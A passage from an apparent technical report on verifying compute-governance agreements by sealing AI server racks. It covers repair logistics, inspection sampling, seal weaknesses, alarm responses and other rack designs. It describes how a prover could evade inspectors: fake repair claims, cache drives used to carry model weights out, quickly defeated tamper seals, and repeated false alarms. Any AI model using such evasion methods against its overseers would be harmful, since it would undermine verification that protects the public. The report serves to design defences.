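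The operator of a sealed rack could avoid unnecessary openings by restarting or resetting a tray remotely after the first faults and requesting an opening only if they recur. Reflection similarly acts once a fault has occurred twice, and *Guard* (2026), which covers managing faulty machines in large clusters, recommends replacing a machine that has needed attention three times in a week.

Technicians can remove the tray before draining it because its coolant couplings close by themselves. They put it on a lift, cap its four NVLink connectors and two coolant couplings, and take it to a workbench for the slower work. They should fit a blank panel over the empty bay straight away, so that the bay might be open for only a few minutes.

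At the workbench, technicians blow air through the tray at 25 pounds per square inch for about five minutes. They then fill it with nitrogen to the same pressure and attach a tag listing the time, technician's name, pressure and coolant type. This work requires a compressor, a pump, a gas cylinder and several hoses and containers. Any of these could hide a small device, but none needs to be near an open rack.

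The nitrogen also gives the inspector a weak clue about tampering. Lenovo suggests testing the pressure when a new tray arrives and tracking how quickly it normally falls. An unexpectedly low reading could mean someone has opened the cooling loop. But an intruder can reach the electronics without touching the loop, and anyone with a nitrogen cylinder can restore the pressure.

The replacement needs a load test before the bay is closed for good, because a faulty spare would mean opening it again. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* (2025) recommends a 20-minute stress test after servicing. Reflection runs an acceptance test of two to two and a half hours on repaired machines, which is a better choice for a rack that should stay closed.

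### Where a substitution could pass unnoticed

Attestation would probably catch a counterfeit GPU, but not a genuine tray with something added. NVIDIA sells software that upgrades and verifies firmware across GB300 compute trays and switches, but it has the same limitation.

The verifier therefore needs to trust the spares before they reach the rack. Both sides could inspect a pool of trays, seal each one and lock them in a shared store. When a tray failed, the inspectors would pick its replacement at random. A prover who had altered one of the spares couldn't choose which rack received it, and the inspectors could pick other trays to take apart completely.

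The empty bay is another weak point, because a prover could leave a device behind the tray or fit one between the tray and the copper spine. The opening is about 4.4 centimetres high, so an inspector would need a lamp and a small camera to compare the connectors with earlier photographs.

The verifier also has to track the parts that leave the rack, since a prover could report a working tray as broken and use it elsewhere. If one compute tray were replaced at each of 96 openings a week, about 385 GPUs would leave their racks every week. In a little over five weeks, that would add up to 2,048 GPUs, as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

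Inspectors probably couldn't detect such a scheme from statistics alone. If the true repair rate were 4% and the prover reported 5%, it would gain 1,000 trays a year, or 4,000 GPUs. The field records above differ by a factor of three, so 5% wouldn't look suspicious. The inspectors should test each removed tray themselves and keep it in the shared store until both sides agree to repair, return or destroy it.

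Storage drives are a more direct way to leak data. NVIDIA fits each GB200 compute tray with four 3.84-terabyte cache drives, each of which could hold five copies of V3. Lenovo tells customers to remove the drives before returning a failed tray, which protects the customer's secrets but gives a cheating prover a way to carry data past every monitored link. Both sides would be protected if they watched the drives being destroyed on site.

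Replacing a cable cartridge is the hardest repair to supervise. According to Lenovo's *Remove cable cartridge*, technicians first have to take out every compute and switch tray, disconnect all power and loosen 54 screws. That exposes all 72 GPUs and the copper spine, so the verifier should treat each replacement as a new installation. If 1% of racks needed this repair each year, a site with 1,389 racks would have about 14 a year.

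### Carrying spares and leaving dead parts in place

The most effective way to open the rack less often is to let it run with broken parts inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting extra GPUs in the enclosure, much as solid-state drives have spare memory. Many NVL72 operators may already have these spares. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors*, NVIDIA recommends running 64 of the 72 GPUs and keeping eight in reserve or on work that can be interrupted. Reflection does the same, with 16 compute trays in use and two as spares.

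At a repair rate of 5% per GPU, each four-GPU tray fails about 0.2 times a year, if every repair involves a compute tray. The rack falls below 16 working trays when a third one fails. The average time until then, in years, is

1 ÷ (18 × 0.2) + 1 ÷ (17 × 0.2) + 1 ÷ (16 × 0.2) = 0.88.

If technicians waited for a rack's third tray failure and then replaced all three trays together, the rack would go nearly 11 months between openings, compared with a little over three months if they replaced each tray as soon as it failed. The site's openings would fall from 96 a week to about 30.

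Waiting that long leaves the rack short of a tray until the inspectors arrive. Calling them after the second failure would still halve the number of openings, to about 47 a week. If they took two weeks to come, the chance of a third failure in the meantime would be about 12%.

Eight spare GPUs are 11% of the rack's 72, which would exceed Cankaya's 10% limit on the cost of a retrofit if the verifier had to pay for them. An operator that already keeps these spares loses much less, mainly the option of replacing each failed tray immediately.

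Never opening the rack is unrealistic at this failure rate. If each fault disabled a whole tray, only about eight of the 18 trays would still work after four years. If each fault disabled just one GPU, about 59 of the 72 GPUs would still work. Some operators might accept that smaller loss for inference, but a few faults will always affect a whole tray or switch.

### Whether the switched layout tolerates dead GPUs better

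Petrie and Aarne argue that spare GPUs are easier to use in an NVL72 than in a grid such as Google's TPU network, where a failed chip disrupts routing. The wiring supports this. In a grid, data passes through neighbouring chips to reach its destination, so other traffic has to go around a dead chip. In an NVL72, every GPU connects to all the switch chips, so no GPU depends on another to pass on its data.

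Reflection's practice also supports the argument. Its software picks the 16 best-performing trays in each rack, and the rack stays usable when one or two of the others fail.

Training can tolerate only a few failed trays because Reflection's scheduler assigns trays in groups of one, two, four, eight or 16. The first two failures have little effect, but a third leaves only 15 working trays, too few for the largest group, and can make the rack unsuitable for its main job. Inference is less sensitive because an operator can often use a smaller group.

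The rack can also tolerate broken switches. It has 18 switch chips, each with 72 ports, one for each GPU, so losing a chip should reduce every GPU's NVLink capacity by one-eighteenth, or 5.6%. An operator could accept that loss for months. Semiconductor Engineering reports that 16 chips are enough for 64 GPUs and that the rack can route around a failed one without losing performance, which seems slightly optimistic given the reduced capacity.

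The rack is weaker in its shared parts, because a fault in the spine, the bus bar or the coolant supply can stop many GPUs at once. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* warns that on the GB200 and GB300, operators may have to manage a fault across the whole set of connected trays. Petrie and Aarne's argument therefore holds for dead GPUs and most switch faults, but spare GPUs don't help when these shared parts fail.

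### Making each opening smaller

The verifier can also limit what an opening exposes by dividing the front of the enclosure into locked shutters, one for each tray, so that a technician can reach only one bay. Another option is a separate seal on the lid of each tray. Someone who reached past an open shutter would then have to break a second seal to touch the GPUs.

These inner seals can be simple because they mainly have to last from one inspection to the next. A site with 1,389 racks would need about 37,500 seals, one for each of the 18 compute trays and nine switch trays in every rack. A routine repair would then expose four GPUs instead of 72, and inspectors could leave the other trays alone if their seals were intact. The spine would still need the outer wall.

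Power supplies should have their own compartment, for the reasons given earlier. The GB200 rack has 48 of them, so if 1% failed each year, they would add about 13 openings a week across the site. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* lists power supplies and their controllers as parts technicians can replace without shutting down the rack. NVIDIA gives the GB200 twice as many supplies as it needs, so a failed one can often wait for the next scheduled visit.

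The power-shelf fans would go in the same compartment, but replacing a fan in a GB200 tray would still mean pulling the tray. Customers can easily replace the cache drives, but these also have to stay behind the inner shutters because someone could use them to carry data out.

A large site can afford to have inspectors attend every opening. If two inspectors spend four hours on each of 96 openings a week, the site needs 768 inspector-hours a week, or about 19 full-time staff. At $200,000 each, they cost $3.8 million a year, less than 0.1% of what 1,389 racks cost. Carrying spares and calling the inspectors after the second failure would mean fewer but longer visits.

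For domestic regulation, the operator's own technicians could replace failed parts on camera, as long as they report every serial number and store the removed trays for later checks. Between two rival states, the verifier's inspectors should attend, and individual shutters and tray seals should limit what either side can see or touch. The prover would also want to erase the tray's memory first, since the verifier's staff might otherwise see the prover's models.

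For export control, the manufacturer's repair system may already provide much of the needed control over replacement parts. NVIDIA tells DGX customers to use only the replacements it supplies, and lets them obtain just three kinds of part: power supplies, power-shelf controllers and cache drives. An exporting government could require NVIDIA to receive and identify each failed tray before shipping a replacement. That would make it harder to collect GPUs through false repair claims, but the customer would be without a working tray for longer.

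### Faster servicing on Vera Rubin

The Vera Rubin NVL72 makes repairs inside a tray much quicker. SemiAnalysis describes a compute tray with no internal cables, where modules plug directly into one another. When NVIDIA announced the platform in January 2026, it advertised assembly and servicing up to 18 times as fast as on Blackwell.

A verifier would see a smaller improvement. Suppose taking apart and reassembling a Blackwell tray takes two hours, and the acceptance test afterwards takes two and a quarter. An 18-fold speed-up would cut the first step to about seven minutes, but the whole repair would still take nearly two and a half hours. Resealing and paperwork would add as much time as before.

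The simpler tray should be easier to inspect. With no loose cables inside, an added wire or board would stand out when an inspector compared the tray with a reference photograph.

Easy removal is a disadvantage if the verifier relies on tampering being slow. An intruder might swap a GPU module in minutes rather than hours, and a module is easier to hide than a 29-kilogram tray. The shutters and tray seals would then matter more, and their sensors would have to raise an alarm early enough for a guard to arrive before the intruder left. Technicians should still exchange whole sealed trays at the rack and replace individual modules only at a supervised workbench.

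## Inspecting sealed racks and responding to alarms

A rack may run for several years, so the verifier has to keep checking that its boundary is intact without spending too much on inspections. The verifier also needs an agreed plan for responding to alarms, because at a large site nearly all of them will be false.

### How many racks to check

The sampling rule used earlier, which assumes that a check never misses an alteration, follows from the chance of picking only unaltered racks. If the prover has altered a fraction *p* of them, that chance is 1 − *p* for one random check and (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* independent ones. The chance of finding at least one altered rack is therefore

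*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Rearranging this gives the number of checks needed:

*n* = ln(1 − *P*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

The verifier needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding tampering that affects 1% of the racks (ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up).

The formula allows for drawing the same rack twice, which inspectors would normally avoid. At a site with 1,389 racks, 1% is about 14 racks. The chance that the first check misses all 14 is 1,375/1,389, the chance that the second also misses them is 1,374/1,388, and so on. The product of these fractions falls to 5% after about 266 checks.

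Sampling works poorly when the prover has altered very few racks. If it has altered only one, 266 checks have a 19% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take 1,320.

Imperfect checks also raise the number of racks inspectors need to visit. If a check reveals an alteration only half the time, they need to visit about 535. If it works one time in ten, checking every rack once gives only a 77% chance of finding any of the 14 altered racks. These figures assume that misses are random. If a type of check can't reveal a particular alteration at all, repeating it won't help.

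The verifier can spread the 266 checks over a year, at about 22 a month, but it should draw from all 1,389 racks each time. If it skipped racks it had already inspected, the prover would know which ones were safe to open for the rest of the year. Repeat visits lower the yearly chance of finding at least one of the 14 altered racks only from 95% to 93%.

An AI verifier could select racks with links to the outside world more often for inspection, as long as every rack keeps some chance of selection. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a similar approach for nuclear safeguards, with higher detection goals for quick routes to a weapon and for routes that use more sensitive material.

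### Four depths of inspection

Nuclear inspectors combine many cheap checks with a few expensive ones. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they first look for missing items, then weigh items or measure their radiation, with an uncertainty of 1% to 10%. They also send some samples for destructive analysis, which reduces the uncertainty to between 0.1% and 1%.

MIRI proposes a similar range of inspections for AI hardware, from looking at the outside of a machine to permanently taking it apart. The costs below assume that inspectors cost $100 an hour, that an idle rack loses $37,000 a day in revenue, and that X-raying all of a rack's trays takes between three days and two weeks.

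| Inspection | Cost per rack | Time out of service | What it can reveal | What it would probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking at the seals and walls | About $100 | None | Broken seals, drilled panels, leaking radio shields | A skilled repair, or anything inside |
| Opening the rack | About $39,000 | A day | Undeclared drives, cables and boards | A device hidden inside a normal-looking part |
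| X-raying the trays | $110,000 to $520,000 | Three days to two weeks | Parts that differ from a trusted reference | Small changes inside a chip |
| Destructive teardown | $4 million | Permanent | Most hidden hardware | Possibly the subtlest changes to advanced chips |

The first level can include some measurements. In MIRI's design, an inspector turns on a radio jammer inside the enclosure and measures how much signal leaks out. The verifier can also cast the electronics of its own devices in clear resin filled with reflective particles and record the particles' positions. A tempered glass plate under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up through the floor.

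These checks are cheap enough that the verifier can inspect every rack instead of a sample. Looking at all 1,389 racks every month would cost about $1.7 million a year, or 0.03% of the price of the hardware. Random sampling is more useful for opening racks, since 266 openings would cost about $10 million. Opening a rack could reveal an undeclared drive that lets the prover keep data through a scheduled memory wipe.

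X-rays are an established way to detect counterfeit electronics, but they require a trusted reference part. Teardowns can reveal more, especially if the verifier may take the hardware away and study it without a time limit. MIRI expects this to discourage even sophisticated tampering in the supply chain, but isn't sure whether the inspector or the attacker would have the advantage.

Tearing down ten racks would cost $40 million and have only about a 10% chance of finding tampering that affects 1% of racks. The chance would reach 95% only if the prover had altered about 26% of them. Sampling individual trays makes more sense. Destroying about 300 compute trays, the sample size worked out earlier for tampering that affects 1% of trays, would cost roughly $67 million, or 1.2% of the hardware's price. MIRI also suggests destroying only selected components that are cheap to replace and good places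 to hide something.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. According to work Ansari cites, the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits, destructive tests and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

### How well seals survive skilled attack

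The most extensive public evidence on seals comes from a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The team counts a seal as defeated if someone can open it and then reseal or replace it without the inspector noticing. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports that the team defeated all 198 seals it tested. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the team had by then defeated all 244 seals it had tested, including some used in nuclear applications.

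The fastest attack on each seal took one practised person 1.4 minutes on average, with a median of 43 seconds, and none required advanced technology. Expensive seals were hardly better, since each extra dollar added about 0.3 seconds to the attack. At 43 seconds each, one person could get past one seal on each of 139 racks in about 100 minutes, so seals can't replace guards or cameras.

The evidence is less complete than these figures suggest. The team confirmed only 7% of its 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests with real users or inspectors, and for 34% it relied entirely on its own judgement. However, the tests may have made seals look better than they are. *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, by Johnston and Garcia, notes that organisations often send their best inspectors, who are unusually alert because they know it is a test.

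Better procedures would help a great deal. Johnston judges that 60% of the attacks have simple, inexpensive countermeasures and another 27% have feasible but harder ones. Many of the simple ones only change how people install or inspect the seal. Inspectors should train on attacked seals so that they know what to look for.

Some attacks are hard to detect even in a laboratory. Johnston and Garcia could not identify a way to detect about 15% of the attacks in an earlier set of 289.

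Before using the IAEA's traditional metal seal, inspectors record unique marks inside its cap. At a later visit, they cut the seal off, replace it and take it to headquarters for examination. The IAEA has described distributing and verifying more than 15,000 of these seals. It has since introduced a seal that inspectors can verify on site with a handheld device. On AI racks, inspectors could routinely verify seals on site and still send a random selection to a laboratory.

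Cameras can make up for some of a seal's weaknesses, but *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) notes that someone can unplug or block them, deliberately or by accident. The IAEA's 2025 report mentions a dual system of containment and surveillance at a storage site in Brazil. A rack should likewise have at least two protections that don't fail for the same reason.

Johnston also proposes "anti-evidence" seals, which start with secret information showing that nobody has tampered with them and erase it when they detect an entry. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide it. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder would have to recreate the erased information, which they don't know. The Los Alamos team built nearly two dozen prototypes.

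### When an imperfect seal still deters

Petrie and Aarne accept that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but doubt that a prover could do this to a large fraction of a data centre's chips without detection. Ansari similarly aims for tamper-evident hardware, supported by inspections like the IAEA's, rather than hardware that nobody can ever break into.

A simple calculation supports this for large violations. If inspectors check 266 of the 1,389 racks each year and recognise only one in ten of the altered racks they see, each altered rack has about a 1.9% chance of being discovered in a year.

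| Altered racks | GPUs | Chance of discovery in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72 | 1.9% |
| 14 | 1,008 | 24% |
| 139 | 10,008 | 93% |

If the gain from cheating is a third of the loss from getting caught, a 93% chance of discovery is easily enough to deter cheating, but 24% and 1.9% are not. A prover that needs 10,000 GPUs would be deterred, but not one that needs only a single rack to steal a model or run a secret one.

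If a violation needs only one rack, the verifier has to either use continuous sensors and guards to make each rack much harder to enter unseen, or trigger a response that makes the entry useless. Checking more racks would also help, but if inspectors still recognised one altered rack in ten, even a yearly check of all 1,389 would have only a 10% chance of finding the violation.

Deterrence also fails if the prover has a method that no inspection can detect. If the verifier thinks there is a 15% chance of this, more inspections can't raise its overall chance of detecting tampering above 85%. The verifier can reduce this risk by using several kinds of seal and keeping some of its capabilities secret. MIRI suggests telling the prover only the minimum sensitivity of a sensor, so that the prover can't be sure an attack that works on a replica will work on site.

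How much a prover would lose by getting caught matters as much as how likely it is to be caught. It loses less if it can plausibly blame a broken seal on a careless technician, or if it already plans to leave the treaty. A verifier therefore needs good records and a reliable way to investigate, as well as good seals.

### What should happen after an alarm

The responses to an alarm range from sending a message to destroying the chips.

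| Response | What it does | Can the parties undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report | Sends a signed alarm to both parties | Nothing to undo |
| Inspect | Brings inspectors to the rack | Yes, apart from lost working time |
| Suspend attestation | Stops the verifier from accepting the rack's signed statements | Yes, after an inspection |
| Erase keys | Makes stored models and data unreadable | Yes, if the prover has copies and both sides install new keys |
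| Disable chips | Makes the GPUs permanently unusable | No |

Erasing keys protects secrets but leaves the GPUs usable. Petrie and Aarne therefore also want the system to report tampering, so that nobody later trusts a compromised chip. Suspending attestation does this without damaging anything, although the rack may lose its permission to do regulated work until inspectors clear it.

Permanent disablement is the only response on the list that can stop an owner who no longer cares about getting caught. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that charge during normal operation and release a destructive voltage into the chip after an alarm. This could work on existing hardware. Another option uses tiny one-time switches throughout the chip, which the manufacturer would have to design in. A third, more experimental option burns the chip with a reactive material.

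Disabling hardware becomes more controversial if someone can do it remotely. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that gives one authority this power over their hardware. Requiring several jurisdictions to agree would spread the power, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

For domestic regulation, reporting and inspection are probably enough. A treaty should also suspend attestation after an alarm, and could let the prover choose whether the alarm erases its keys too. Automatically disabling the hardware makes sense mainly for exports that inspectors may never see again.

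### The cost of false alarms

The expected yearly loss from false alarms is

number of racks × false alarms per rack per year × loss per alarm.

A laboratory fibre seal gives an optimistic starting point for estimating false alarms. Williams, Britt and Humble (2015) used pairs of linked photons to reveal whether someone had intercepted the light and sent a substitute (*A tamper-indicating quantum seal*). They calculated a detection probability above 99.99%, with a one-in-a-billion chance of a false alarm in each ten-second sample. A year has about 3.16 million such samples, so one seal would average 0.0032 false alarms a year. With one seal on each of 1,389 racks, the site would average about 4.4 false alarms a year.

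At MIRI's price of $4 million a rack, disabling all 72 GPUs and replacing the rack each time would cost $17.5 million a year. Confining the damage to one tray would cut this to about $1 million, if the price is divided equally among the 18 compute trays. Suspending the rack for a day would cost about $160,000.

| False alarms per rack per year | False alarms a year at the site | Loss if each disables a rack | Loss if each disables one tray | Loss if each stops a rack for a day |
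| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0032 | 4.4 | $17.5 million | $1.0 million | $0.16 million |
| 0.01 | 14 | $56 million | $3.1 million | $0.5 million |
| 0.1 | 139 | $556 million | $31 million | $5.1 million |
| 1 | 1,389 | $5.6 billion | $309 million | $51 million |

In the second row, the site already loses 1% of its hardware every year. A sensor on a working rack would probably have more false alarms than the laboratory seal, because it is also exposed to heat, vibration and repairs.

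Responding by tray cuts the total loss 18-fold only if the number of alarms stays the same. If every tray has its own sensor, and each produces as many false alarms as a rack sensor would, there will be 18 times as many alarms and the total loss will be no lower. It is better to keep the sensors in the outer wall and use a second sensor in each tray to confirm which tray, if any, the intruder has reached.

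Requiring two sensors to agree can greatly reduce the loss from false alarms. Suppose each rack has two independent sensors, and each gives one false alarm a month. Across the whole site, both sensors in a rack would give false alarms within a minute of each other less than once a year. Disabling the rack each time would cost about $3 million a year. But an intruder would need to avoid only one of the sensors, and a power surge could trigger both. Petrie and Aarne instead suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable the system by defeating one part of it. This protects better against attack, but a false alarm from any sensor would trigger the response.

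A sensible compromise is to let any one sensor report an alarm or suspend attestation, but require agreement between different kinds of sensor before disabling a chip.

### Telling a dead link or power cut from tampering

If a system sends a message only when something goes wrong, an attacker can silence it by cutting the cable. Petrie and Aarne propose a frequent "all OK" signal instead. If the signal doesn't arrive on time, the verifier investigates. They also want a battery to keep the sensors running when the outside power fails.

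A rack's controller could sign a short message every minute containing its sensor readings, a running count and a random number the verifier recently sent. The random number prevents the prover from replaying old messages. If the network link fails, the controller keeps recording and sends the missing entries when the link returns. A complete sequence with normal readings suggests that only the link failed. If the controller also recorded a loss of outside power, the verifier can check the time of the outage against records from neighbouring racks.

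The prover controls the building's electricity, so a power cut across the whole hall doesn't rule out tampering. The verifier needs to know whether the sensors kept working throughout the cut. A controller that draws five watts would need 360 watt-hours to run for three days, about as much as five laptop batteries hold. If the battery runs out and leaves a gap in the record, inspectors should check the rack before the verifier accepts its signatures again.

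Loss of contact alone should never disable the chips when inspectors can reach them. Otherwise, one power cut that outlasted the batteries could destroy $5.6 billion worth of hardware. For exported racks, the choice is harder because a thief could also cut the link and wait. These racks could stop working after a fixed period without contact and start again once the verifier has inspected them.

### Settling a disputed alarm

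Most alarms will have an innocent explanation. If the site has 4.4 false alarms a year and a 1% yearly chance of one real entry, only about one alarm in 440 will be real, so the first response to an alarm should take little effort and shouldn't imply guilt.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, and note that arms control studies recommend a permanent commission of experts for this. If doubts remain, the verifier can concentrate its inspections on the suspicious site. The IAEA does something similar when it recounts a nuclear facility's whole inventory, which is slow and expensive. The verifier could next seek more intrusive access, and in an emergency it could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its chips.

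The parties could set a deadline for each step of the response to a rack alarm. The prover might have an hour to send the sensor records and camera footage, and a day to admit inspectors. Both sides would examine the seal together, and each would keep a copy of the measurements. If they still disagreed, they could send the seal to a jointly chosen laboratory. They could keep only that rack out of service, since stopping the whole site would cost about $51 million a day.

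Several harmless-looking alarms can be suspicious together. If a site has an expected 4.4 alarms a year, 12 or more would occur by chance in about 0.2% of years. A cluster like that could come from a faulty batch of sensors, or from a prover testing how the verifier reacts. Johnston and Garcia describe burglars who set off a bank's alarm night after night until the police stop taking it seriously. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to discourage a prover from building up a large violation out of many ambiguous ones.

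The agreement must also cover refusals to admit inspectors. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) told Iran that without reports on its affected nuclear sites, and access to verify them, it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable. A rack agreement should treat a missed inspection deadline as a violation in itself and suspend the rack's attestation until inspectors are admitted, so that the verifier can act without first proving what happened inside.

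## Testing the choice on other and newer rack designs

Sealing a GB200 NVL72 at the cabinet wall works because its fastest chip-to-chip network stops there. On many other AI systems, that network extends into the next cabinet, or into more than a hundred others, so sealing one cabinet would leave the heaviest traffic outside.

Much of the difference comes from the short reach of copper cables. At these speeds they can connect two cabinets at most, according to Xu's (2025) keynote for the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. Larger groups need optical fibre, and Huawei's newer optical links reach more than 200 metres.

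In the table, a domain is the set of chips that share the fastest network.

| System | Status, December 2026 | Chips per cabinet | Chips per domain | Cabinets per domain | Fast links between cabinets | Power per cabinet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB200 NVL72 | Shipping | 72 | 72 | 1 | None | About 120 kW |
| GB200 NVL36x2 | Product | 36 | 72 | 2 | Copper | About 66 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | In production | 72 | 72 | 1 | None | Up to 240 kW |
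| AMD Helios | Shipping | 72 | 72 | 1, extra wide | None | Unconfirmed |
| NVIDIA Kyber NVL144 | Roadmap | 144 | 144 | 1 | None | Unconfirmed |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra NVL576 | Roadmap | 72 | 576 | 8 | Optical | Unconfirmed |
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | In use | 72 | 144 | 2 | Copper | Unconfirmed |
| Google Ironwood TPU | In use | 64 | Up to 9,216 | 144 | Optical | About 70 kW on average |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Shipping | 32 | 384 | 16, four of them for switches | Optical | About 35 kW on average |
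| Huawei Atlas 950 | In commercial use | 64 | Up to 8,192 | 160 at full size | Optical | Unconfirmed |
| Huawei Atlas 960E | Roadmap | Unconfirmed | Up to 4,096 | Unconfirmed | Optical | Unconfirmed |

### Systems that fit in one cabinet

The Vera Rubin NVL72 keeps the GB200's arrangement, with all NVLink traffic inside the cabinet. VentureBeat gives its NVLink capacity as 260 terabytes per second, double the older rack's. Roach (2026), in *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, describes one already running OpenAI's workloads in July.

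AMD's Helios also passes the test. ServerNews' *AMD запустила стоечную платформу Helios AI с 72 Instinct MI455X* (2026) describes 18 nodes of four GPUs in one wide rack, so a locked shutter for each tray should work here too. Hsiao's *AMD expands server CPU ambitions* (2026) reports that AMD has now made its first revenue shipments. If the cabinet is 1.2 metres wide and otherwise the size of an NVL72, its wall would cover about 13.4 square metres, 43% more than the NVL72's for the same number of GPUs.

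Hewlett Packard Enterprise plans to connect the GPUs in its version of the Helios rack with a custom Ethernet switch, according to EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* (2026). Many companies make Ethernet equipment, so a prover might find it easier to attach an undeclared machine to this rack than to an NVLink rack, which makes the wall more important.

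Sealing NVIDIA's Kyber rack would put 144 GPUs inside one tamper boundary. Lockwood describes 36 trays with four GPU sockets each, divided between two chassis in the same rack. A large circuit board replaces the copper spine. The board has 78 layers and replaces more than 20,000 cables, according to 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a Chinese article on an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. An inspector could check the board's surface quickly but would need X-rays to look for an added connection inside it.

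The same board may be delaying Kyber. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, cites SemiAnalysis for the delay and attributes it to manufacturing problems with the board. NVIDIA denies the delay and says its plans haven't changed, according to Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*. Either way, nobody can yet measure a production Kyber rack for an enclosure. Its power draw is also uncertain. DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* gives the figure for the 2025 plan, and NVIDIA has since changed the design without restating it.

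### Pairs of cabinets

The NVL36x2 is a version of the GB200 for buildings that can't power or cool a full NVL72 in one place. It splits the 72 GPUs between two racks and joins their switch trays with copper NVLink cables. Each GPU can send 0.9 terabytes per second over NVLink, so the 36 in one rack can send 32.4 terabytes per second. Carrying all of that to the other rack takes 162 cables at 1.6 terabits per second each.

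Sealing each rack separately would leave those cables exposed, and they have 18 times the capacity of the same GPUs' cluster ports. But the racks have to stand close together, so one enclosure can go around both. A shared enclosure for two adjacent cabinets needs about 13.4 square metres of wall, compared with 18.8 for two separate enclosures.

Amazon's UltraServers also need an enclosure that can hold more than one rack, because a one-rack limit would split both versions in half. The Trainium2 version has 64 of Amazon's own AI chips in two racks, and the Trainium3 version has up to 144.

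NVIDIA also considered joining two NVL72 racks back to back with copper. It dropped the idea after cloud companies objected to the odd layout and the extra maintenance, according to 龙's article. Those companies would presumably also dislike a security enclosure that made their racks equally awkward to service.

### Fibre between cabinets

NVIDIA's planned Rubin Ultra NVL576 would no longer fit in one cabinet. The Decoder describes eight 72-GPU racks in a single NVLink domain, with a working prototype based on the GB200. SemiAnalysis (2026) says the system will introduce co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip, to the NVLink network. 龙 writes that problems with these optics will probably delay the system or keep volumes small.

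Even if the product is late, the prototype shows that NVLink on GB200-generation hardware can extend outside the cabinet, given the right switches. An inspector who seals an ordinary GB200 rack should therefore check the switch trays for optical connectors and not rely on the model name.

Google has connected racks this way for years. Each Ironwood rack holds 64 TPUs, Google's AI chips, in a 4 × 4 × 4 grid with copper links inside. Sixteen links leave each of the grid's six faces, 96 in all, and run over fibre to optical switches that steer light with small mirrors. Up to 144 racks can form one pod. A verifier could seal these switches with their mirrors in fixed positions, which would limit the fast network to an agreed group of racks without enclosing all 144.

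Huawei's full Atlas 950 would have the most cabinets of any single design, with 128 for compute and 32 for switches. Together they would cover 1,000 square metres. *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026) reports that the version presented in July 2026 was smaller, with 1,024 chips. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives the launch dates as 30 September in China and 30 November in other countries.

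### An NVL72 and a CloudMatrix 384 compared

The CloudMatrix 384 is the more important Huawei system for now because so many are already running. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 groups of this generation by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Suppose a verifier puts one seal around each cabinet of a CloudMatrix and one around an NVL72.

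On the NVL72, all 64.8 terabytes per second of NVLink capacity stays inside the tamper boundary, and an operator running inference can unplug nearly all the slower links that cross it.

Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, describe a very different layout. A compute cabinet holds four nodes, each with eight AI chips and seven switch chips. Every switch chip has 16 links to a second layer of switches in other cabinets, so the number of fast links that cross the wall is

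4 × 7 × 16 = 448.

BestHub's *Inside Huawei’s CloudMatrix384* puts the outgoing capacity of each switch chip at 448 gigabytes per second, or 28 per link. The cabinet can therefore send out 448 × 28 gigabytes per second, or about 12.5 terabytes per second. That is 392 gigabytes per second for each AI chip, nearly eight times what an NVL72's cluster ports provide per GPU.

The operator can't unplug these links without splitting the system into 48 separate eight-chip servers connected by a slower network. Two nodes in the same cabinet have no direct fast connection, so fast traffic between them goes out to the switch cabinets and back. A cabinet seal encloses 32 chips, but the only fast traffic that stays inside it is among the eight chips of each node.

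The exposed fibres are also hard to tap. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Inside Huawei Atlas 900A3 SuperPoD (CM384) Supernode Wiring Scheme* lists 56 optical ports per node for the fast network, which makes 2,688 cables across the system. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives a matching figure of 14 optical modules per chip, or 5,376 modules for 384 chips, which is two per cable. The modules are a short-range type that uses multimode fibre, and these links mostly have too little spare light for a passive splitter.

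Even if splitters worked, monitoring would be expensive. Recording random samples from 2,688 cables in both directions would take 21 sets of the $25,000 equipment that Cankaya describes, for a total of $525,000. That is 6.4% of the $8.2 million price that Lockwood gives for a CloudMatrix. The modules also spread each direction over eight fibres, which could multiply the cost.

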